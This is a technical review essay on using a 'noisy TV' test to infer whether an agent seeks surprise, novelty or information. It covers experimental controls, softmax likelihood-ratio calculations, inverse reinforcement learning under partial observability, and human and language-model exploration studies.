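Comparing a television that shows a finite set of images with one that shows an endless set separates a reward for unfamiliar images from a reward for surprise. The result that matters is whether the agent loses interest in the finite set. A longer stay at a television with more images doesn't separate the two rewards, because the surprise per frame also rises. The television should stay in one place, as the cells do in *Curiosity-Critic*, so that the observer doesn't mistake an interest in new places for an interest in new images.

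If the television has an off switch, an agent that only wants certainty may use it, whereas one that wants to discover each new frame needs the television on. The television should already be running, because if the agent triggers the noise itself, doing nothing could mean either that it dislikes noise or that it is indifferent. An agent that makes the effort to walk over and switch off a running television shows that it prefers the television off.

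The observer should repeat the test with the memorised loop. An agent that wants to save electricity will switch off the loop too, but an agent that wants only to be certain has no reason to, because it already knows what the loop is showing.

A remote control that refreshes the picture lets the observer count how often the agent chooses to change it. In a maze in *CIG*, an agent can call up any number of new wall colourings without moving. A record of its position alone would not show a fixation on doing this, so the observer should also log the presses.

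**Noise that cannot bear on any task.** An agent may watch a random screen because it thinks the screen might help with something else. To rule this out, the observer should generate the frames independently of everything the agent could want to know, and give the agent enough experience to learn that they are independent. The agent has to believe this too, since an agent that suspects a hidden message has a practical reason to keep looking.

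### What to measure

The basic measure is the share of time the agent spends at the noise. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) put a noisy television in one room of a maze and compared an agent using random network distillation with one using SGCRL, a method that trains an agent to reach a specified goal. Task success fell by similar amounts, about 11% with random network distillation and 8% with SGCRL. But the agent using random network distillation spent two to four times as much of each episode in the television's room as the SGCRL agent, and it continued to do so after it had found the goal.

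Coverage was misleading in that experiment because the researchers counted each combination of place and noise as a separate state, for a total of 371. The agent with random network distillation reached 91% of these states and the other agent 36%. The higher figure partly reflects time spent collecting variations of the noise, so it is weaker evidence of better exploration than it would be in an ordinary maze.

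The share of time an agent spends in the room with the television means little without a baseline, because even an agent that moves at random visits a room in the middle of a building more often than one at the end of a passage. The observer should measure the time spent in the same room when the screen shows noise, when it plays the loop and when it is off, and should swap the positions of the television and its alternative between runs.

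The experimenter should next record how the share changes over repeated visits, to distinguish a reward for surprise from a reward for learning the frame probabilities. Each visit should begin from the same starting point, with something unexplored available elsewhere. The trend is informative only while the agent is still learning, since an agent with a frozen policy can't learn to watch less.

The observer can also require the agent to walk farther, or give up points from a task it values, to stay at the television. Without such a penalty, the test can show that the agent prefers noise to a bare corridor but not how strongly. If the agent chooses the television 88% of the time with no penalty, and half the time when going there loses it 2 points, the television is worth about 2 points to it. Penalties also let the observer compare different goals on a common scale. Amin and Singh's maze,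 where the agent gives up x for y at a certain distance, measures the penalty in steps.

### From choices to odds

Counting choices is only half of the inference. The observer also needs to know how likely each candidate goal makes those choices, which takes a choice model, a rule that turns rewards into probabilities. The most common one is the softmax rule. When the agent picks between options A and B, the rule gives

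P(A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two options. Equal rewards give even chances, and a larger difference makes the better option more likely without making it certain. Rawat and Rust explain that economists and computer scientists arrive at this formula in different ways. In the economists' version, the agent always takes its best option, but each option also has a small random bonus that only the agent can see. If those bonuses follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, an outsider sees exactly the softmax probabilities. In the computer scientists' version, the agent gets an extra reward for keeping its choices varied.

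Suppose an agent stands at a fork. One way leads to a television with four equally likely frames, the other to a corridor it has already learned, and after each look the agent returns to the fork. For a surprise-seeking agent, the rewards are 2 bits and 0 bits. With these numbers in the formula, it chooses the television with probability

exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.881

An indifferent agent chooses it with probability 0.5.

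The agent goes to the television nine times out of ten. To weigh the evidence, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the ten choices under each goal and divides one product by the other. The result is the likelihood ratio:

(0.881⁹ × 0.119) / 0.5¹⁰ = 0.0380 / 0.00098 ≈ 39

The ten choices are about 39 times as probable if the agent seeks surprise as they are if it is indifferent. (The number of ways to arrange nine choices among ten is the same for both goals and cancels.)

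But an agent with an observation goal, such as seeing the images change, could do the same. If it values a look at the television at 2 units, it also chooses the television with probability 0.881. The likelihood ratio between the two goals is then 1, so further choices at this fork would not distinguish them, however many we observed.

The observer now replaces the random television with a loop that the agent has memorised. Surprise falls to zero on both sides of the fork, so a surprise-seeking agent chooses the loop with probability 0.5. The agent that likes changing images still chooses it with probability 0.881. This time the agent picks the loop five times out of ten:

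0.5¹⁰ / (0.881⁵ × 0.119⁵) = 0.00098 / 0.0000127 ≈ 77

This result favours surprise-seeking over the observation goal by about 77 to 1. It doesn't distinguish surprise-seeking from indifference, because both predict an even split at the loop. The two ratios concern different rivals, so the observer can't multiply 39 by 77.

The table extends the calculation to other controls. Each entry is the probability that the agent chooses the source over the learned corridor, assuming every goal the source satisfies is worth 2 units. In the last column, the television is random and the agent sees it through a camera that generates its reports at random.

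| Goal | Random television | Memorised loop | Still picture | Random tones, no screen | Television through a random camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Information about the current frame or tone | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Seeing images change | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Being next to the screen | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| None (indifferent) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

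The television alone leaves four of the five goals tied. The loop still doesn't separate surprise from information about the current frame. The observer needs the faulty camera for that.

An observer with a limited budget can use such a table to decide what to try next. Amin and Singh choose environments one at a time, each time picking the one that would rule out the most rewards if the agent gave its least helpful response. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also treats the choice of environment as a way to infer the reward, and notes that earlier proofs about multiple environments take the environments as given. At the fork, if the agent seeks surprise, each choice at the television gives on average 0.47 bits of evidence against indifference, and each choice at the loop gives 0.63 bits against the observation goal. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 therefore takes about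 14 choices at the television or 11 at the loop.

### When the choice model is wrong

The rule of exp(reward in bits) is an assumption, and the odds depend heavily on it. Nothing about the agent gives the observer a reason to measure reward in bits. In nats, the same television's reward is 1.39, the probability of choosing it drops to 0.80, and the ratio falls from 77 to 9.

More generally, the rule should be exp(β × reward), where β measures how sharply the agent responds to differences in reward. The table shows the effect of changing β, with rewards in bits.

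| β | Probability of the preferred option | Nine television choices in ten, against indifference | Five loop choices in ten, against the observation goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 5.4 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 16 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 0.69 (equivalent to nats) | 0.80 | 27 to 1 | 9.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 39 to 1 | 77 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 16 to 1 | about 570,000 to 1 |

The ratio of 39 is close to the highest that nine choices in ten can give, because the result best fits an agent that chooses the television 90% of the time. The ratios in the last column have no such limit. With β = 2, an agent that likes changing images would almost never choose the corridor, so five visits to the corridor look like overwhelming evidence against that goal. Ten choices don't justify odds of 570,000 to 1, which come from assuming that the agent makes hardly any mistakes.

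The observer can estimate β by varying the penalty for visiting the television. If the penalty is c points and a visit is worth v points to the agent, then under the softmax rule log[P / (1 − P)] = β(v − c), where P is the probability of going. Measuring P at two penalties is enough to find both β and v. The agent that goes 88% of the time with no penalty and 50% of the time with a 2-point penalty has v = 2 and β = 1. Measuring P at more penalties would test whether the relationship is a straight line.

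A wrong baseline can distort the result just as much. A baseline of 0.5 for the indifferent agent is correct only if nothing else about the fork affects its choice. If the door to the television is wider and an agent moving at random would go through it 70% of the time, then nine visits in ten favour surprise-seeking by only 3 to 1. The observer should therefore measure the baseline with the screen off.

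The multiplication also assumes that the choices are independent. In the economists' version, the agent's hidden bonuses have to be drawn afresh for each choice, which Rawat and Rust call a restrictive assumption, made largely to keep the computation manageable. An agent that tends to repeat its last choice violates the independence assumption. If it decided once and then always repeated itself, all ten visits would count as a single choice, which is 1.8 to 1. Separate training runs from different random seeds are better evidence than more visits by one trained agent.

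How far ahead the agent plans can also matter. The full softmax rule replaces r with the agent's total expected reward from that choice onwards. This makes no difference at the fork, because the agent returns to the same place either way. But if each choice committed it to five frames of television or five steps of corridor, the television's total would be 10 bits higher without discounting, and a surprise-seeking agent would choose the television more than 99.99% of the time.

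The observer has to combine the likelihood ratio with their prior beliefs. Someone who thought surprise-seeking 100 times less likely than indifference would still think it about 2.6 times less likely after a ratio of 39 in its favor. The ratio also compares only the goals on the list. At the random television, the ratio of 39 supports seeking information about the current frame exactly as much as it supports seeking surprise.

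### Inferring goals and beliefs together

So far the observer has known what the agent believes, because the experiment was designed to control those beliefs. Outside such an experiment, the observer has to infer the agent's beliefs and goals at the same time. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) developed a method for this in *Inverse Rational Control*, to understand how animals forage. The method assumes that the agent acts rationally given its beliefs about the world, even if those beliefs are wrong.

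Their test case has two boxes in which food appears and disappears at random. A coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it holds food. The agent can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest. Food adds 1 to its reward, walking subtracts 0.2, and pressing subtracts 0.3. The simulated agent also had mistaken beliefs. For example, it put the probability of food appearing in the first box at 0.2 per step, when the real figure was 0.15.

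The observer sees the lights and the actions but not the agent's beliefs. The method starts with a guess about the agent's costs and assumptions about the boxes, and uses it to estimate the agent's probable beliefs at each step. It then adjusts the guess to make the observed actions more likely under a softmax rule, and repeats the two steps until the fit stops improving. Wu and colleagues report that the method recovered the simulated agent's costs and mistaken assumptions.

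This method centres on beliefs, but it fits an ordinary reward on states and actions, R(s, a), which the agent averages over its beliefs.

In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) use the same average to learn a reward from people's comparisons between pairs of behaviour. They note that a reward model based only on the latest observation can go wrong, because two histories can end in the same observation but leave different beliefs. Averaging over beliefs fixes this, but the reward is still linear in the belief. In *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) describe the reward as a weighted sum of features of states and actions, and also average those features over the agent's beliefs.

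These methods have no parameter setting that represents wanting to be surprised or wanting to be sure. Suppose an animal sometimes opened a box just to find out what was inside. If the model allowed only a reward that depends on state and action, R(s, a), we would have to explain the extra openings some other way. Perhaps opening the box takes little effort, or the animal overestimates how often food appears. The model might fit the data well and still give the wrong explanation.

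The necessary change is to add a term that depends on the belief itself, as in a ρ-POMDP. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) and *involve-MI* (2022) use such rewards to plan, but an observer could also fit one to behaviour. For a possible surprise-seeker, the reward would be

ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a) + w H(o | b, a)

Here H(o | b, a) is the entropy of the observation after action a, or the average surprise the agent expects, and w is the weight the agent gives it. This reduces to the ordinary method when w is zero, and the agent avoids surprise when w is negative. Replacing H with the expected information gain would make the agent seek information instead.

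At the fork, this gives one equation for each experiment. Let r be the reward for being at the screen, whatever it shows. With β = 1, choosing the random television 88% of the time means r + 2w = 2. Many pairs of values satisfy this, including r = 2 with w = 0 and r = 0 with w = 1. An even split at the memorised loop, where H is zero, means r = 0, so w = 1.

Adding the term requires a new parameter and a belief b that covers the television's rules as well as the current frame. Otherwise the fit can't represent an agent that is still learning how often each frame appears. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) make the same distinction between beliefs about the current state and beliefs about the environment's rules in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*. They argue that beliefs about the state are easy to infer when the observer has a record of everything the agent saw and did. Beliefs about the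 rules were harder to infer in their study of how doctors allocate livers for transplant, because the doctors learned from their own unrecorded judgements of success. With a television, the observer can record every frame but still has to assume what the agent believed at the start and how it updates its beliefs.

A reward on beliefs also changes the computation. Djeumou and colleagues can calculate an agent's expected reward from how often it takes each action in each state. That is not enough here, because an agent can have different beliefs in the same state. The observer needs to know how often each belief occurs, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Wu and colleagues already divide beliefs into a limited number of bins. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes an older approach that checks whether the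 agent's action was best at each of a finite number of beliefs.

Fitting a belief-directed goal has partial precedents. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, reviewed the main inverse methods and found that nearly all of the original work infers a utility function on states and assumes that the agent can see the state. Their own method adds several parameters, one of which measures how the agent responds to surprise as it updates its beliefs, ranging from complete intolerance to a liking for it. They present these parameters as an "as-if" description of behaviour and make no claim about what goes on in a decision-maker's head. They also stress that an observer can conclude nothing from behaviour without assuming something about how the agent plans.

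When an agent's beliefs and rewards are both unknown, different combinations of the two can explain the same behavior. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a method that estimates both together can't distinguish a high reward from overoptimistic beliefs without a further assumption. They assume that the agent's beliefs about the world are fairly accurate. An agent might watch the television because it expects a valuable message. A 10% chance of a message worth 20 points and a 1% chance of one worth 200 both have an expected value of 2 points per look, the same as the surprise in the example.

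Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that avoided this problem by fixing the reward. A server wants to win the game, so the researchers could treat the goal as known and infer what each player believed about where to serve. The television test instead fixes the agent's beliefs so that the observer can infer its goal. The agent learns the frame frequencies, the loop and the uselessness of the images before the first choice that counts. The observer checks that it has learned them, for instance by testing its predictions directly.

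## The test carried out on people

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, ran a version of the noisy-TV test on people. They built a maze with a large random region, recorded how people behaved around it, and asked which reward best explained their choices. They had to infer the reward because, unlike in most experiments with machines, the researchers had not programmed it.

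### A maze of pictures

The maze had 61 pictures, or states. A participant saw one picture at a time with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk led to the next picture. Three of the pictures were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Each participant had to find a goal five times, and each search, called an episode, began at state 1 or 2. Participants knew what the goals looked like and how much each was worth, but not how many other pictures there were or how the pictures were connected. The researchers said they could not tell participants whether the experiment was deterministic or random.

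| States | Number | What the three disks do |
|---|---|---|
| Progressing states (1 to 6) | 6 | One leads a step closer to the goals, one leads to a trap, and one changes nothing. In state 4, the last of these leads to a random noisy state instead. |
| Trap states | 2 | Two lead to a trap state, and one leads to state 1. |
| Noisy states | 50 | Two lead to another noisy state at random, and one leads back to state 4. |
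| Goals | 3 | The episode ends. |

The 50 noisy states serve as the television and contain no goal. Two of the disks bring up a random picture, much as a remote control brings up a random channel. The disk that leads back to state 4 is the same in every noisy state, so that participants don't get lost there.

The last step of the route, from state 6, almost always led to the same goal. The chance of reaching one of the other two was about 1 in 100 million. The researchers randomly chose whether this goal would pay each participant 2, 3 or 4 francs. Participants who had found the 2-franc goal could therefore hope to find one that paid more, but those who had found the 4-franc goal knew there wasn't one.

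The researchers analysed 57 of the 63 participants: 21 with the 2-franc goal, 19 with the 3-franc goal and 17 with the 4-franc goal. They excluded two people who did not finish and four who took more than three times their group's average number of actions in episodes 2 to 5, which they treated as a sign of inattention. Three of those four were in the 4-franc group, which had the least reason to explore. A person who could not stop clicking through the noisy region would also take many actions, so this rule may have removed some of the clearest cases of fixation from that group.

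### What each reward predicts in the maze

The researchers compared rewards for surprise, information gain and novelty. Here surprise depends on the current picture and the disk the agent clicked, and information gain is about the fixed rules, meaning where each disk leads. Novelty is

r = −log p(s)

where p(s) is roughly the share of the agent's past steps that it spent at picture s.

Something can be novel without being surprising. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a kitchen whose fridge has gone for repair. If you knew the fridge would be gone, the kitchen without it is novel to you but not surprising.

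This measure of novelty is relative, so it need not fade as a participant takes more steps. Suppose a participant has taken 200 steps, half spread evenly over the 50 noisy pictures and half over the eight progressing and trap states. Each noisy picture accounts for 1% of the steps and has a novelty of 6.6 bits. Each of the other eight states accounts for 6.25% and has a novelty of 4 bits. These figures would be the same after 2,000 steps in the same proportions. The noisy region stays more novel because its visits are spread over more pictures.

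To check that different rewards would lead to distinguishable behavior in the maze, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated 500 agents for each reward, all with no interest in money, plus 500 that clicked at random.

| Reward | Median actions to finish episode 1 | Share of time in the noisy region over episodes 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 57 | Falls |
| Novelty | 68 | Rises |
| Surprise | 74 | Rises, and by episode 5 more than half of the agents get stuck there |
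| None (random clicks) | 236 | Stays very low |

The information-seekers lost interest partly because their initial beliefs strongly favoured disks that always lead to the same place. With all 61 states known, the researchers' formula gives an expected gain of about 5 nats for a disk the agent has never tried and less than 0.01 nats after a single try. An agent whose initial beliefs allowed for more randomness could keep learning from the 101 random disks, each with about 50 possible results, long after the experiment ended. So continued interest in the region doesn't by itself rule out information-seeking. When the researchers later fitted this reward to people's choices, they let the initial beliefs vary.

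### What people did

During the first episode, people learned to avoid the traps and spent more time in the noisy region. The share of their steps spent there rose by 7 to 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval) from the first half of the episode to the second. Some of this rise comes from the maze's design, because nobody can enter the region before reaching state 4. The researchers also made sure that everyone entered it at least once, by giving the random result to whichever disk a participant tried first at state 4. But the agents that clicked at random spent very little time there, so people were not clicking at random.

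In episodes 2 to 5, people could return to the goal they had found or look for a better one. They searched longer and spent a larger share of their time in the noisy region when their goal was worth less. That share correlated negatively with the goal's value (confidence interval −0.70 to −0.32).

The 2-franc group searched for about as long in episode 5 as in episode 2. The evidence for no trend over a trend was modest, at 3.7 to 1. This looks like fixation, but four episodes are a short time in which to see 50 pictures. People typically took fewer than 100 actions per episode, and even after 100 random draws from the region, about one picture in eight would still be unseen.

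The 4-franc group showed the least interest in the region, but some of its participants still spent a noticeable share of their time there even though they had already found the best goal.

People might also wander into the noise because they had forgotten the way back to the goal, so after the last episode the researchers gave participants a sheet of pictures and asked them to draw the connections. At least 75% correctly drew each link on the path from the traps to state 6, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. The sheet also included one of the noisy pictures, which 28% linked to state 4. Half of those people had never made that transition, so they had apparently worked out that the noisy pictures behave alike. The researchers' algorithms cannot do this because they keep separate counts for every disk.

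### Comparing four explanations

The researchers then fitted four algorithms to the choices. Each one follows the softmax rule, with a probability for disk a proportional to

exp(β_ext Q_ext(a) + β_int Q_int(a))

Q_ext and Q_int are the money and the intrinsic reward that the agent expects if it clicks the disk and continues from there. The weights β_ext and β_int could differ between the three groups, and between the first episode and the later ones. The algorithms differed only in the intrinsic reward, which was novelty, information gain, surprise or nothing. With no intrinsic reward, an agent can still explore because it starts with an optimistic estimate of the money it will find, but this estimate falls as its searches fail.

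Three of these algorithms had 27 adjustable numbers, and an algorithm with that many can fit a set of choices well without describing how people made them. The researchers therefore used cross-validation. They fitted each algorithm to two-thirds of the participants and measured how well it predicted the choices of the remaining third, repeating this until each third had been held out once. Novelty best explained the choices of most participants, and information gain came second. Novelty also came first within each of the three groups.

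The method might favour novelty regardless of which algorithm produced the choices, so the researchers tested it on simulated agents whose rewards they knew. They used each algorithm to generate choices for several groups of 60 agents and repeated the comparison, which identified the correct algorithm every time. This check, called model recovery, shows that the method can tell the four candidates apart, but not that the true explanation is among them.

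The researchers also ran each fitted algorithm through the game 1,500 times and compared the results with people's on 43 summary statistics, such as the length of a search and the share of time in the noisy region. The novelty algorithm came closest to people overall, though the surprise and information-gain algorithms roughly reproduced several of the patterns. The researchers discarded 35% of the simulated surprise-seekers for failing to finish or taking far too long, compared with 13% of the novelty-seekers and 10% of the people.

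The novelty algorithm also predicted single clicks. Its most likely choice matched the participant's more than 40% of the time in episode 1 and more than 60% in episode 5, compared with 33% for guessing. Much of this improvement may come from people returning to a goal they already knew, which the money half of the algorithm predicts. The accuracy therefore supports the algorithm as a whole more than it supports novelty in particular.

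Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their algorithms as tools for summarising thousands of actions with about 30 numbers, and they conclude that the algorithm based on novelty gives the most accurate summary of those they compared. They do not claim to have found the mental process behind people's choices. They did not test an algorithm based on a simple liking for varied pictures, which would also draw people to the region.

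### Hope, habit and a remote control

A participant who has found only the 2-franc goal has a reason to search the noisy region, because the next unfamiliar picture might be worth twice as much. The researchers consider it rational for this group to keep searching, though they think people spent too much of the search in the noisy region. An ordinary goal about money could explain much of what the 2-franc and 3-franc groups did.

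The 4-franc group matters most because hope of more money cannot explain its visits. But it had only 17 members, and mistakes could account for some of them. The drawing task tested whether people knew which pictures connect, not which disk makes the connection, so someone could draw the route perfectly and still click the wrong disk at state 4. Habit may have made this mistake more likely, because a person who tends to try the left disk first would have found the random result there at state 4 and might later click it again without wanting noise. The algorithms allow for a general preference for one disk but not for differences between people.

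Mistakes can explain why people entered the region, but they explain less well why people stayed. Someone who entered by accident and then clicked at random would leave after three clicks on average. Recording the number of entries and the length of each stay separately would therefore help to distinguish mistakes from attraction. Participants also lost only time by visiting, so the result doesn't show how much they would give up to visit.

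The experiment had no equivalent of the recorded loop. If the disks had led through the same 50 pictures in a fixed order, the pictures would have been just as rare. A novelty-seeker should still have visited them, but a surprise-seeker should have lost interest after learning the order. Without this control, the case for novelty over surprise depends on the fitted algorithms.

An earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues partly fills the gap. Twelve people explored a maze of ten pictures and a goal, in which taking the same action at the same picture always had the same result. They needed 118 actions on average to find the goal for the first time, compared with about 10,000 for random clicking. Novelty explained their exploration better than surprise or uncertainty did, but surprise helped to explain how quickly they relearned the maze after the researchers secretly swapped two pictures.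 However, as with the knowledge-seeking agents, a maze without noise is poorly suited to separating surprise from information gain.

Modirshanechi and colleagues acknowledge that their result seems to contradict a long-standing belief that people aren't drawn to noisy TVs. They point out that their participants brought up a new picture with each click, as with a remote control, rather than passively watching grey static. They compare this to scrolling through videos on social media. Their result is therefore evidence about a television that people control, and it leaves open whether anyone would sit and watch static.

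### Whether novelty is a goal about beliefs

Even if novelty is the right explanation, it may not be a belief-directed goal. A count of past visits only records what the agent has observed. A person might know which picture comes next and have no doubts about the maze, yet still find the picture novel because they have rarely seen it. Novelty would then be an observation goal that depends on past observations as well as the present one.

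Xu and colleagues note that their formula for p(s) has another interpretation. In their maze of 11 pictures, it is

p(s) = (visits to s + 1) / (all visits + 11)

This is the share of past visits that were to s, with one visit to each picture added at the start. It is also the probability that a Bayesian observer would assign to seeing s next if they assumed that each picture appears independently of the others. Novelty is then the surprise of an observer who ignores the current picture and the chosen action, which would make novelty belief-directed.

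Counts can also be inferred from probabilities. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a bonus that estimates how often an agent has met an observation from how much its predicted probability of that observation changes when it meets it again. In an example with four possible observations, the inferred count is always the true count plus one. An agent could therefore calculate the same novelty reward from a tally or from its predictions, and its choices would look the same.

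An experimenter could distinguish the two interpretations by telling people how common a picture is before they see it. If novelty depends on a tally, this information should make no difference. If it depends on a belief about frequencies, a picture that people expect to be common should attract them less from the start.

In the fitted algorithms, old visits gradually drop out of the count, so the reward depends on what the agent remembers rather than on everything it has seen. But a memory of past pictures isn't a probability for something unknown. So without a test of this kind, an observation goal explains the attraction to the noisy region at least as well as a belief-directed goal does.

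### Evidence that people follow learning progress

Other experiments have found that people prefer activities in which they are improving. Hou and colleagues also reward machines for learning progress, to keep them away from noise, so people who seek such progress should eventually tire of a noisy TV.

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 382 people who played a guessing game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each trial, a participant guessed which of two foods a monster liked and learned at once whether the guess was right. In three families, the monster's appearance determined the answer, by rules of varying difficulty. In the fourth, the answer was random. After 15 practice trials with each family, participants freely chose which family to play on each of 250 trials. The researchers told 196 of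 them to learn as much as possible about all the families for a later test, and told the other 186 to choose whatever they wished.

People without a learning goal spent 23% of their time on the random family, close to an equal share. Those told to learn spent 37%, more than on any other family. They didn't know the answers were random, and repeated failure looks much the same whether a rule is difficult or doesn't exist. Many were probably looking for a rule, though an observer who saw only their choices might conclude that they liked noise.

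Ten and colleagues then modelled the value of each family as a weighted sum of a person's recent success rate and recent improvement. This model beat models with only one of the two terms for more than 70% of the people in each group. Those who mainly followed improvement chose the random family less than those who mainly sought difficulty. They were also more likely to master all three learnable families (64%, against 35% of the difficulty-seekers).

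Luck can also look like improvement. If we split a person's last 15 guesses at the random family into groups of seven and eight, the difference between the two success rates has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points from chance alone. Someone who follows recent improvement may therefore return to the random family after a few lucky guesses.

*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that offered 55 people no reward. Participants guessed where each of three characters would reappear from behind a hedge, and could switch characters at any time. One character's position varied widely around a stable average, another's varied little around an average that kept changing, and the third was in between. People were more likely to switch when their predictions had stopped improving.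 When choosing the next character, they favoured novelty and expected learning progress. Novelty had the larger effect at first, but its effect later shrank. They liked the noisiest character least.

In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found both influences in 102 children playing a similar game. Researchers still disagree about how to define learning progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) propose a formula that uses absolute values and call for new experiments to distinguish between the rival definitions.

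Differences between the tasks could be why novelty best explained people's behaviour in the maze. People in the maze had 50 noisy pictures to discover, and possibly a better goal, but they were never asked to make predictions or told how well they were predicting. The guessing games had three or four options, which soon became familiar, and people were told whether each guess was right. This left little novelty to seek and made improvement easy to notice. The analyses also differed. Ten and colleagues left familiarity out of their main model because it depended only on people's own earlier choices. Modirshanechi and colleagues regard learning progress as a form of information gain and did not fit it as a separate reward.

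*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes a task in which novelty failed to predict people's choices. Its 194 participants turned over cards at four tables to learn which of two decks at each table had more cards of a given colour, knowing that a paid test would follow. They tended to return to tables they had already sampled more, because they still found those hard to judge. Uncertainty predicted their choices better than expected information gain did. But on about a fifth of the trials, when they were very uncertain about both tables on offer, they chose the one they knew better.

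The hedge experiment shares a problem with the maze. Poli and colleagues excluded four people who never switched characters, since their data could not show what makes people switch. A test for fixation should include such people in the analysis, because never switching is itself a result.

### Whether anyone has tested an artificial agent this way

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used a noisy TV to infer an artificial agent's goal when the testers did not already know it. In the existing experiments with noise, the researchers chose the agents' rewards. Several recent studies of artificial agents use parts of the design.

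Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, put adults, children and trained agents into the same game, a simplified relative of Minecraft with no score. They measured entropy (how evenly a player spreads its time over different situations), information gain and empowerment (the player's control over what happens next). In adults, all three correlated with more successful exploration. It mattered that the researchers knew the agents' rewards, because agents trained with a reward for entropy ended up with less entropy than agents trained with other rewards. An observer who assumed that an agent's goal is whatever it achieves most of would have been wrong about them.

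Language-model agents are closer to the case of an unknown goal, because nobody explicitly rewards them for exploring. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each without assigning a task. The agents stacked blocks, laid out patterns and invented versions of bowling and basketball, and a language model sorted the records into categories. All 13 had a file describing them as curious and easily bored, so they may have explored because they were following instructions. The researchers also ran five agents without the file. The island had nothing that worked as a noisy TV.

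Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let five language models choose which of six potions to learn to brew, and compared them with 175 people. People gradually explored and learned different potions, while most of the models either kept making one potion they had mastered or performed poorly. Repeating a certain success gives no surprise and teaches nothing, which counts against either surprise or learning being the models' main goal in this game. But every recipe was fixed, so the game contained no noise. Adding a potion that succeeds or fails at random would turn it into a noisy-TV test.

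*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) fits regression models to the choices of people and language models in an open-ended task to estimate how far uncertainty and empowerment guide those choices. The same kind of analysis would work on choices between a random potion and a learnable one.

If a language-model agent ignored the random potion, that would be weak evidence about what it wants, because these agents often fail to act on unexpected information even when it would help them finish the task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) planted complete solutions in the agents' environments. In one set of tasks, the agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50% of those cases.

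## How the test can mislead

An agent can watch a noisy television without valuing information for its own sake, and an agent that does value it can walk away.

### Watching because the information is useful

In the Tiger problem, an agent faces two doors, and a tiger is equally likely to be behind either one. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. The agent can first listen, which loses 1 point and correctly indicates the safe door 85% of the time. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) uses this problem to compare agents rewarded only with points to agents also rewarded for information.

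Let p be the accuracy of listening, c its cost, R⁺ the reward for the right door and R⁻ the reward for the wrong one. The expected rewards are

listen once, then choose: pR⁺ + (1 − p)R⁻ − c

choose at once: ½R⁺ + ½R⁻

so listening is worthwhile when

(p − ½)(R⁺ − R⁻) > c

In Tiger, the left side is 0.35 × 110 = 38.5, so an agent whose only goal is to score points would give up as many as 38.5 points to listen once.

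The agent should also listen more than once. If it can listen as often as it likes and doesn't discount the future, its best plan is to listen until one door is ahead by three reports. This takes 4.2 listens on average, finds the safe door 99.5% of the time and earns about 5.2 points. At that point the agent has 0.034 nats of uncertainty left, and listening again would reduce its expected score by 0.82 points. If the agent also earns w points for each nat of information, the extra reward can't change the plan unless w is greater than about 24.

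Cooper and Velasquez's simulations agree with this calculation. A planner with no reward for information chose correctly in 99.5% of episodes and averaged 5.15 points. With w = 1 the figures were 99.5% and 5.23 points, and with w = 20 they were 99.4% and 5.19, all within the margin of error. Their formula for a single listen also implies that an agent could dislike information by as much as 139 points per nat and still listen. (Their table gives a threshold of about −5 instead of −139, which doesn't follow from the formula, but both are negative.)

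*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) measures the value of information by comparing the best planner with one that plans as if it will never update its beliefs. In Tiger, the second planner assigns no benefit to listening, so it opens a door at once, with an expected score of −45 points. The best planner's expected score is about 50 points higher, so information is worth that much to an agent that places no value on it for its own sake.

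Agents can also learn this behaviour from task rewards alone. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a small language model to choose among three slot machines with unknown odds, and rewarded it only for winning. The odds stayed the same for 30 rounds on average and then changed. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play by someone who knows the odds, the model scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling, a standard method with exploration built in. When the odds lasted only one round on average, so there was little use in learning them, the model's score fell to 0.04.

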